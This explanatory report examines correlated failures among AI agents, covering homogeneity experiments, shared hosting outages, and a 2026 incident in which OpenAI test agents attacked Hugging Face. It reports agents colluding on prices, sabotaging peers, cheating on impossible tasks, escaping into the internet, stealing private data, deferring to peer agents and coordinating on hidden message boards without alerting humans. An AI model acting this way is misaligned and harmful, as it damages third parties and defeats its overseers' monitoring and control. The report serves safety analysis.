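Checking one agent against the right answer can reveal an error that all the agents share, but testing one agent does not reveal a shared choice that does harm only because many agents make it at once. A better model may not help, since it may pick the fastest supplier even more consistently. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which describes an experiment with four agents drawing on one electricity reserve, uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for individually harmless actions that add up, through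 a shared environment, to an avoidable harmful outcome.

### Same names, same projects, same prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes experiments with groups of agents running on the company's Claude models. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time to build a game together. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of changes that keeps one programmer's work apart from another's. Agents that pick the same name from an almost unlimited range probably have much the same plan.

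Agents in another group were told to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. A firm that ran such a group to collect many different ideas would have received mostly these two. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

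Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but all do badly if everyone defects. The agents could communicate, and they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, lowering their total reward. A more varied group would probably have contained the damage, because some players would have kept cooperating when the first one defected.

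Agents failed to share a system fairly when it had limited capacity for their jobs. With no other means of coordinating, they wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often is a reasonable way for one agent to get ahead in a queue, but it gains nothing when every agent does it.

In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't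 prove it, because sellers who compete fiercely also end up at the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were.

A shared disposition can also help a group. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began sabotaging them. With Claude Mythos 5, however, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

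Most of Anthropic's examples of agents making the same choices are brief anecdotes, with no count of how often each result occurred. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, but it did not test groups of people for comparison.

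### Facts that only one agent holds

Giving the purchasing firm's writer and reviewer different documents helps only if the two agents share what those documents say. Anthropic tested whether agents do this with a "hidden profile", a task from social psychology. Four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four held favoured the worse option, while those that should have decided the choice were spread among them. Each agent therefore had to share its own facts, and the others had to give them weight.

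Anthropic ran 400 trials for each model. Groups on Mythos 5 gave a majority to the better option about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of trials. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of the groups did about as well as chance, or worse, even though they held enough information to decide correctly.

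This weakens the claim that decentralised groups use local knowledge. Giving each agent its own documents gives the group more knowledge, but the group may still base its decision on what every agent already knew. The firm might then trust the decision more than it should, because four agents with different sources agreed on it.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, looked for the cause. In one of their 65 tasks, a group must choose where to evacuate a town. One agent is told the river is just below the bridge, and another is told a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, the two facts rule out the bridge. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7%.

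For 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, so their earlier failures came from not sharing them. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the tasks also differed between group sizes.

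A shared model may have little to do with this failure, because people fail in the same way. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for single agents with all the facts. Each AI group in both studies used only one model, so the results cannot show whether a group of different models would share its facts more readily.

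It is also unclear how much the problem will shrink as models improve. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better, with Mythos 5 far ahead. Li and colleagues, who tested older models, found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would do.

### People and agents on the same two roads

Anthropic's experiments on sameness lack a human comparison, but a traffic game provides one. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had players choose each day between two identical roads. Travel on a road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players using it, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the players split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

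Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads in each of 60 rounds. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road to avoid the expected rush, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that left the crowded road alone would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Hardly any did, and the pattern still held after 100 rounds.

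The agents took other drivers into account, as instructed, but they all ended up on the same road because each made the same prediction and reacted to it in the same way. Something similar happens in *Theory of Scene* (2026), where identical agents harvest from a common pool. Each predicts that the others will harvest and therefore decides to harvest first, and the pool collapses.

Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning did much better, averaging 62 minutes compared with 96 for groups of 20 agents. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. Of 100 agents, 98 followed the tip less than 10% of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did. The comparison isn't strict, since the people played for a bonus and at a different time.

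The size of the effect depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning pushed agents the same way but added only three to five minutes to the average journey. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning level crowded onto one road even without the warning.

### How much difference in context is enough

Deployed agents rarely receive identical prompts, so it matters how much their contexts must differ before their choices do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the same researchers tested a very small difference. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of order, but every agent also saw a correct record showing that A was working again.

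If all nine agents choose A, they finish six jobs and B goes unused. With the best split between A and B, they finish eight. Even if each agent chose at random, with a 74% chance of picking A, the group would finish 7.4 on average. The researchers gave some groups a random number in each prompt without saying what it was for.

| Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
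|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| One number shared by all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

The last two rows come from the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol and Gemini agents chose A about equally often in both, so the improvement came from differences within each group. Haiku agents all chose A whatever number they saw. A trivial difference in context can make agents on one model choose differently from each other and have no effect on agents on another, so a firm would have to test its own agents.

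Agreement on one server did not always cause waste. In a further test with Haiku and Luna, sending every job to A wasted nothing when only six jobs were waiting or when the agents had a second round to finish.

Anthropic's search for software flaws is a more realistic example of agents on the same model producing different results. In one arrangement, 45 agents received the same prompt to search 15 open-source projects and shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. In the other, agents worked alone, each on an assigned section of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were in both sets. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, which suggests that agents on one model can find different flaws when given different assignments.

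The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The separate agents found only 21 flaws, so the overlap could not have been larger than that, and the group found 12 of them (57%). The group also used about 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents, and roughly half of the flaws it found lay outside the directories assigned to them. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Differences in budget and search area could therefore explain much of the result.

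The agents' behaviour within the group may be better evidence of variety. They started with the same model and prompt, but built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Agents that can see what others have already found have a reason to look elsewhere, whereas the 30 game builders had no earlier work to react to when they picked their branch names.

### Whether another developer's model would choose differently

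Running agents on models from several developers may add less variety to their ideas than a firm expects. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

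Responses to unrelated requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of the data and found that responses with different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest averages between models are therefore no higher than would be expected if their ideas differed. Some repetition remained after this correction, as repeated answers from one model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

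Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. But models that keep repeating one idea are a problem for a firm that wants a range of ideas, even if people do too. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request to 15 newer models from three developers, 80.5% of the responses still included the river. Across twelve topics, asking for something more surprising cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

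Agents on different models can also grow more alike by working together. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had agents with different roles score computer code, job applicants or research papers over several rounds, with each agent seeing the group's feedback. Their scores moved closer together and towards the ends of the scale. In the hiring task, one deliberately biased agent swayed the others, and its influence lasted after the researchers removed that agent. Groups that mixed models had the same problems. This is conformity, which can also arise in real incidents. It differs from the traffic game, where the drivers made the same choice without communicating.

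Mixing may do more for competition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms both reduced collusion. In the traffic game, the researchers mixed agents with people but never mixed models, which they name as a test still to run. None of these experiments gave agents the varied context they would have in a working firm, where one may have spent months on a single supplier's letters while another has handled only disputes.

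## Outages of shared hosting

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users during overlapping hours. Agents running on any of the three models could have stopped working, however good their judgement, and a firm's backup model from a second developer might have been down too. The evidence that the outages shared a cause is uneven, although the day looks like a common-cause failure.

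### Three outages in one morning

The table puts the companies' status updates and statements on one clock. California was seven hours behind these times.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause of its errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI, affecting ChatGPT and Codex |
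| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix for the routing error |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only two older and current Opus models are still affected |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

Anthropic's updates come from *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy kept by IsDown, a service that monitors status pages. The closing time for OpenAI's incident comes from a similar copy, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error. It also reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, without giving details, and that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

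Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the incident records that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's outage at 16:16. If the routing error ended with OpenAI's fix at 15:17, the overlap was only 34 minutes, plus any overlap with a second spell of errors that OpenAI recorded later. Most Claude models had also recovered well before 16:16.

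Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure because users complained about it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google acknowledged no incident and that its service history showed none for that day.

### A possible link in Memphis

SpaceXAI uses its computing capacity for Grok and also rents it out. After an outage, the company apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

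Anthropic was one of its customers. According to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two Memphis data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic contracted for all the capacity of the older one, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the newer one. SpaceXAI's statement did not identify the building that failed.

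The timing also suggests a link, since Claude's errors and Grok's outage began seven minutes apart. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), another copy of status records, lists 166 Anthropic outages between 18 March and 7 October 2026, or about 0.8 a day. If Anthropic's outages were unrelated to Grok's, the chance of one beginning within seven minutes before or after the start of Grok's would be about 0.8%. This figure is rough, because a status page records when staff noticed a problem and because the seven-minute window was chosen after the event.

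A shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor xAI has confirmed one, and the evidence does not establish that Memphis brought down Claude. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which would fit either a separate fault or a company that lost one site and moved its work to others.

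The case for including OpenAI is much weaker. Its trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, and the company reported a different kind of fault and has no known contract for hosting in Memphis. ITPro found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally. This counts against the early suspicion that a cloud or network company used by all three AI services had failed, though the three could still share a dependency that appears on no public status page.

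### How often chance alone would produce an overlap

While the services were still down, Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. A short calculation can estimate how unusual this is.

Suppose three services fail independently. Each is down for a share u of the time, in incidents of average length d, so each starts a new incident about u/d times an hour. A triple overlap begins when one service fails while the other two are already down. The other two are both down with probability u², so a particular service completes the trio u² × u/d times an hour. Any of the three can be the last to fail, which gives

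rate of triple overlaps ≈ 3u³/d

All three are down for u³ of the time, so the average overlap lasts u³ divided by this rate, or d/3.

The outages Pingoru counted for Anthropic total 276 hours and 57 minutes, an average of about 1 hour 40 minutes each. The next table assumes that all three services had Anthropic's outage record, using different measures of how often Claude was down.

| Measure of downtime | u | Expected triple overlaps |
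|---|---|---|
| Official uptime of claude.ai, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 0.64% | One in about 240 years |
| Official uptime of claude.ai, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 1.18% | One in about 39 years |
| All outages that Pingoru counted, 18 March to 7 October 2026 | 5.7% | About three a year |

The formula cubes u, so the last row, with nine times as much downtime as the first, has about 700 times as many overlaps.

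The official figures evidently leave out or discount partial failures. The 0.64% in the first row, from Anthropic's status page, amounts to 14 hours in 90 days, but the same page lists about 20 hours of incidents affecting Claude's models and logins for 12 to 26 August alone. Like those 20 hours, Ticong's 93 minutes count all the time that incidents were open, so the last row is the fairest comparison. But it includes many faults that few customers would notice, and most of the three overlaps a year would never be reported in the news.

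Overlaps are routine under looser measures, such as counting every hour with an open incident of any kind. In June 2026, Pingoru recorded an open incident for claude.ai in 365 of the month's 720 hours, and for OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to call its models, in 392. Those numbers add up to 757, so both services had an incident open in at least 37 hours, whatever the causes.

The three services don't really have the same record. By Pingoru's count, OpenAI's API had 90 outages between 27 January and 7 October, with an average length of 26 minutes, and was down 0.65% of the time. For services that differ, the rate becomes

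u₁u₂u₃ × (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + 1/d₃)

With these figures for OpenAI, and Anthropic's 5.7% for both Claude and Grok, the formula gives one triple overlap in about 19 months. This assumes Grok has the same record as Claude, which is a guess.

Outages also cluster at certain hours, even when the services share no equipment. Of the 14 incidents Anthropic listed for 12 to 26 August, excluding a fault in the status page itself, ten began between 13:00 and 21:00 UTC (6 a.m. to 2 p.m. in California). Heavy use and engineers' software changes could both explain this. If every incident at all three companies fell in the same third of the day, triple overlaps would be nine times as common, and the first row's 240 years would fall to 27. Some hours may be harder for every provider, just as some inputs were harder for all of Eckhardt and Lee's programs.

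Calculating the odds only for the three services that happened to fail is also misleading. Five large providers form ten possible groups of three, and overlapping outages in any of these groups would have prompted the same question.

Even if chance overlaps were very rare, that would not show that the outages shared a cause, because a shared cause might bring down all three services even less often. If a shared cause did so once in ten years and chance produced an overlap every 19 months, coincidences would outnumber shared causes by about six to one. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation for the triple overlap on 3 September. The calculation is of little help in judging whether the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause, for which the close start times and the Memphis contracts are better evidence.

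### When users move to the next service

Outages can also spread between companies that share no equipment, because customers switch from one to another. When Claude and Grok fail, some of their users open ChatGPT, and some agents switch to a backup model automatically. If the extra demand exceeds OpenAI's capacity, its service fails because the other two did, which makes this a cascade rather than a common-cause failure.

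When hosting providers fail, even a small share of their users can overload the remaining ones. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its users split evenly between the other two, each of those needs 105% of its capacity. If two fail, the third is overloaded once about 22% of the failed providers' users switch to it. Programs that repeat failed requests add to the load. A provider much larger than the others would have more room for users who switch to it.

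ITPro reports that some people on the social network X proposed this explanation for 3 September. It fits the order of events, since OpenAI failed last. But agents that switch automatically do so in seconds and most people switch in minutes, so switching alone doesn't explain the 80-minute delay. Rising demand as the American working day began might also have contributed. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error.

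A routing error can overload part of a service even if total traffic does not rise. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change on 14 July 2026 sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, which overloaded it for 40 minutes. An influx of users would make such a mistake more damaging, but there is no published count of requests to OpenAI that morning to show whether one happened.

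Users do switch services during an outage, but there is little evidence from other outages that they bring down the next one. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that use of Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot increased during an earlier ChatGPT failure, but it gives no figures and reports no overload at any of them.

Agents could make a hosting outage worse. People retry a failed website at different times, and some give up, but thousands of agents with the same failover rule would all switch to the same backup at once, much as Anthropic's test agents flooded a limited queue.

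### Outages with a documented shared cause

For each of four outages in July 2026, OpenAI published an explanation of what changed, how the fault spread and what ended it. The record of 3 September lacks these details.

| Date | What went wrong | Services affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | A routing change overloaded part of OpenAI's capacity | ChatGPT on the web | 40 minutes |
| 19 July | Cloud maintenance removed one copy of a database | ChatGPT and some Codex requests | 57 minutes |
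| 23 July | A provider's maintenance removed network routes | ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 6 hours 42 minutes |
| 25 July | A configuration update broke an internal service | ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 51 minutes, then 34 |

The longest outage began at an infrastructure provider. OpenAI explains that the provider was doing routine network maintenance on 23 July when its maintenance system wrongly extended the work to more devices, including some that carried traffic in and out of whole regions. This removed routes that OpenAI's services used to reach one another, so requests failed or timed out. BTW Media counted 18 components on OpenAI's list of affected services, 12 of them parts of the API. Unrelated customers lost access because their requests depended on the same routes.

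OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions about an hour after the trouble started, and the provider later reversed its change. The provider's automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then switched on across additional regions and began dropping traffic there. OpenAI doesn't say why the defence switched on, but rerouted or returning traffic can resemble an attack. A backup in another region of the same provider would have escaped the first fault but might still have failed when the defence began dropping traffic.

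The outage of 19 July combined a common cause with a cascade. According to OpenAI, cloud maintenance took one regional copy of a database behind an internal identity service out of service, and the remaining copies could not handle the full load. Requests slowed or failed, which made caches (stores of recent answers) less useful and sent more work to other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic away. The system began rejecting requests as a safeguard, and recovery started only when engineers redirected traffic by hand.

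A faulty configuration at OpenAI cut off an internal service that several products needed for logging in. Engineers reversed the configuration and tried to block it, but a bug in the deployment system left it unblocked, and on 25 July an automated process installed it again about an hour and a half after the first recovery. A firm whose agents used the API, and whose staff planned to take over with ChatGPT, would have lost access to both.

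Two failures in late 2025 reached far more companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) traced its outage of 20 October to the software that maintains the network address of a database service in Northern Virginia. AWS ran several copies of that software so that it could survive the loss of one, but the copies together caused the fault. A delayed copy replaced the current addresses with an old list, another copy deleted that list as out of date, and programs could no longer find the database. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but its system for starting new virtual machines depended on the database and took until the afternoon, Pacific time, to recover, so the outage could also affect customers who did not use the database.

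Cloudflare filters and relays traffic for a large share of the web. On 18 November 2025, a change to permissions in one of its databases put duplicate entries into a file that its bot detector reads. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed on machines throughout Cloudflare's network. ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many people, although neither developer was at fault. By Cloudflare's account, its status page also went down, by coincidence, and because the page ran on equipment outside Cloudflare's network, some engineers suspected an attack on both the page and the network.

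Anthropic has also documented failures with outside causes. In *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, it said an error at an unnamed supplier triggered a two-and-a-half-hour outage in October 2025. The error also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's own infrastructure, which slowed recovery. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted Claude's tools for mail, calendars and search for about 25 hours, according to Anthropic. The model could still answer, but an agent that needed a customer's email could not do its job, and an agent from another developer would have needed the same Microsoft servers.

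### A backup on the same cloud

Suppose the purchasing firm runs its three agents on one developer's model and keeps another developer's model as a backup. If each model is down 0.64% of the time, the firm would lose 56 hours of service a year without the backup. With a backup that fails independently and takes over at once, it loses about 22 minutes. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud or network that both use, the loss rises to nearly six hours, which is still far less than without a backup.

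A firm may not know that its AI providers share hosting. Claude and Grok come from competing companies, and a customer could reasonably have treated them as separate until SpaceX disclosed its contracts with Anthropic. ITPro quotes Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who argues that customers need to map their dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath their AI providers. Customers can do this only as far as providers disclose that infrastructure.

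Buying models through a cloud company can hide a shared host. A firm that buys Claude and a rival model through the same cloud still has only one host. Anthropic's status page has separate entries for Claude on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud. Buying Claude through two of these clouds gives the firm a second host, but both versions might depend on some service that Anthropic runs.

A separately run service can stay up while another from the same developer fails. Anthropic reported uptime of 99.92% for Claude for Government and 98.82% for claude.ai over the 90 days to 10 June 2026, and 100% and 99.36% over the 90 days to 26 August. The government service probably has far fewer users, so lighter demand may explain part of the difference.

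A backup on separate equipment is useless if the agents don't switch to it. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected some Codex requests with the error code normally used when a program has sent too many requests. A program that treated the code as accurate would slow down and try the same service again, even if a working alternative was available.

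## Incidents involving shared tools, data and workspaces

A shared tool or workspace can lead many agents to do the same harmful thing, whereas an outage stops every agent that depends on the failed host. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to work alone, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes two ways many agents can go wrong at once. One is a cascade, in which agents influence one another and a harmful idea or goal can pass from one to the next. The other is a common cause, in which a harmful feature of a shared environment, such as a developer's main code store or a popular website, can affect every agent that encounters it, even if the agents never communicate.

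Neither route requires an agent to have a lasting hidden goal. A model may behave well in almost every setting and badly in one, and its copies are likely to behave badly together when they all encounter that setting. Anderson concludes that developers cannot rule out a mass failure by showing that their models have no consistent harmful goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a service they all used to fetch software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written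 by two of its staff and one from Redwood Research.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, looking for information on how OpenAI scored the test. They gained high-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

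The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because the answers they already had would have passed. They had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine their work and fail anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Hundreds of agents had relied on one paper that did not describe the test they were taking, much as the purchasing firm's three agents might all rely on last year's rules.

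### Peer influence and common causes

The agents' written reasoning shows that they influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them announced a breakthrough.

Some agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and the first agent dropped its objection. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped make them this deferential.

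A group of agents began with no leader, but some agents soon became leaders. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to that agent. Splitting work among many agents therefore doesn't keep decisions decentralised if the agents readily accept instructions from whichever one starts giving them.

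Common causes also played a large part. OpenAI's models had improvised a message board as early as May. OpenAI erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the software service, and agents created new ones within two days of the restart. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up another five hours earlier. The research model was trained while an improvised board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of communication.

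The impossible tasks were another shared cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives.

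| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scoring program | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or credentials that others could use | 66 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents had their own reason to join, and it was nearly always the same one. They learned where to look from other agents' messages, and some also used those messages as an excuse.

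It is unclear how strongly the messages changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The 90% figure comes from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, not from all the agents OpenAI launched. An experiment could separate the messages' influence from the agents' existing inclination to cheat by giving fresh copies of the model the same impossible tasks and showing the messages to only half the copies.

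OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by erasing the board. This cut the connection between the agents, but the model, the impossible tasks and a shared software service remained, and the agents soon made another connection.

### Whether separate agents refuse separately

Agents on the message board often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical or outside their task, but METR found that this rarely limited what they did. It describes one agent that decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes others that left the board, and says some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data.

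Agents could not stop the attack by refusing to take part, because the others could carry on. Even if 90% of the 533 agents had refused, 53 would have been left. The purchasing firm's approver has more power, because no contract goes out without its signature. If ten agents each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, and any one refusal could block an action, they would block it 65% of the time. Copies of one model would block it less often, because they tend to refuse or agree together.

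The agents could informally veto each other's actions, with mixed results. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. In a separate case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The purchasing firm would have the same weakness if it sent out every contract that the approver had not rejected within an hour, instead of requiring the approver's signature. Both vetoes also relied on the proposing agent to cooperate, because no permission system enforced them.

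None of the agents is known to have alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority.

If the 1,200 agents had been independent and each had a 0.25% chance of reporting, at least one report would have been 95% likely. Their silence would then be strong evidence that any one agent was very unlikely to speak up. But most were copies of one model in similar circumstances, so we may learn little more from the silence than how that model behaves when it has no obvious person to tell. A firm that added more copies would do little to make a warning more likely.

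Relying on each agent to refuse harmful work can also fail, because agents that would refuse may not understand what they are being used for. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group split its campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents, none of which saw enough to object. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails against this method.

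Barriers that limit the damage from a break-in can also hide a pattern of abuse. If the purchasing firm's approver has access to only one contract at a time, someone could split a €60,000 purchase into four contracts of €15,000, each below the €20,000 limit. The approver would need to see the supplier's other contracts to detect the split and refuse.

### Missing safeguards and reviewers that share a model

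OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in these tests to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests. In later experiments, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

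These results make it hard to predict from the incident how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. They are also OpenAI's own assessments of a case it had already studied, and a monitor may do worse on a new kind of misconduct. Every agent in the test ran without the safeguards, so their absence was a common cause.

People missed several warnings too. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to the improvised board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the software service failed in early July, responders treated the failure as a security problem and repaired it, but the response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

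The outside investigation also had a problem with shared models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a misleading description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

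METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. A different model might also have been too lenient, so this is only weak evidence that sharing a model caused the problem. Still, a reviewer adds little protection if it accepts the same excuses as the agent it reviews. Anderson recommends always running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

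OpenAI has continued to investigate what its models did to other organisations. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the attack as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found.

### One software service for many tests

The service through which the agents communicated was also a shared tool, and access to it was too broad. Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to it with the same credential. The agents started their first message board using the credential OpenAI had given them, without needing to break in. Separate credentials with narrower permissions would have made it harder for one test to affect another.

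Agents later took administrator control of the service, which other workloads relied on for their software. In one test, an agent replaced a trusted item in the service's store with a version it controlled. Any workload that fetched the item under its usual name could have run the agent's code.

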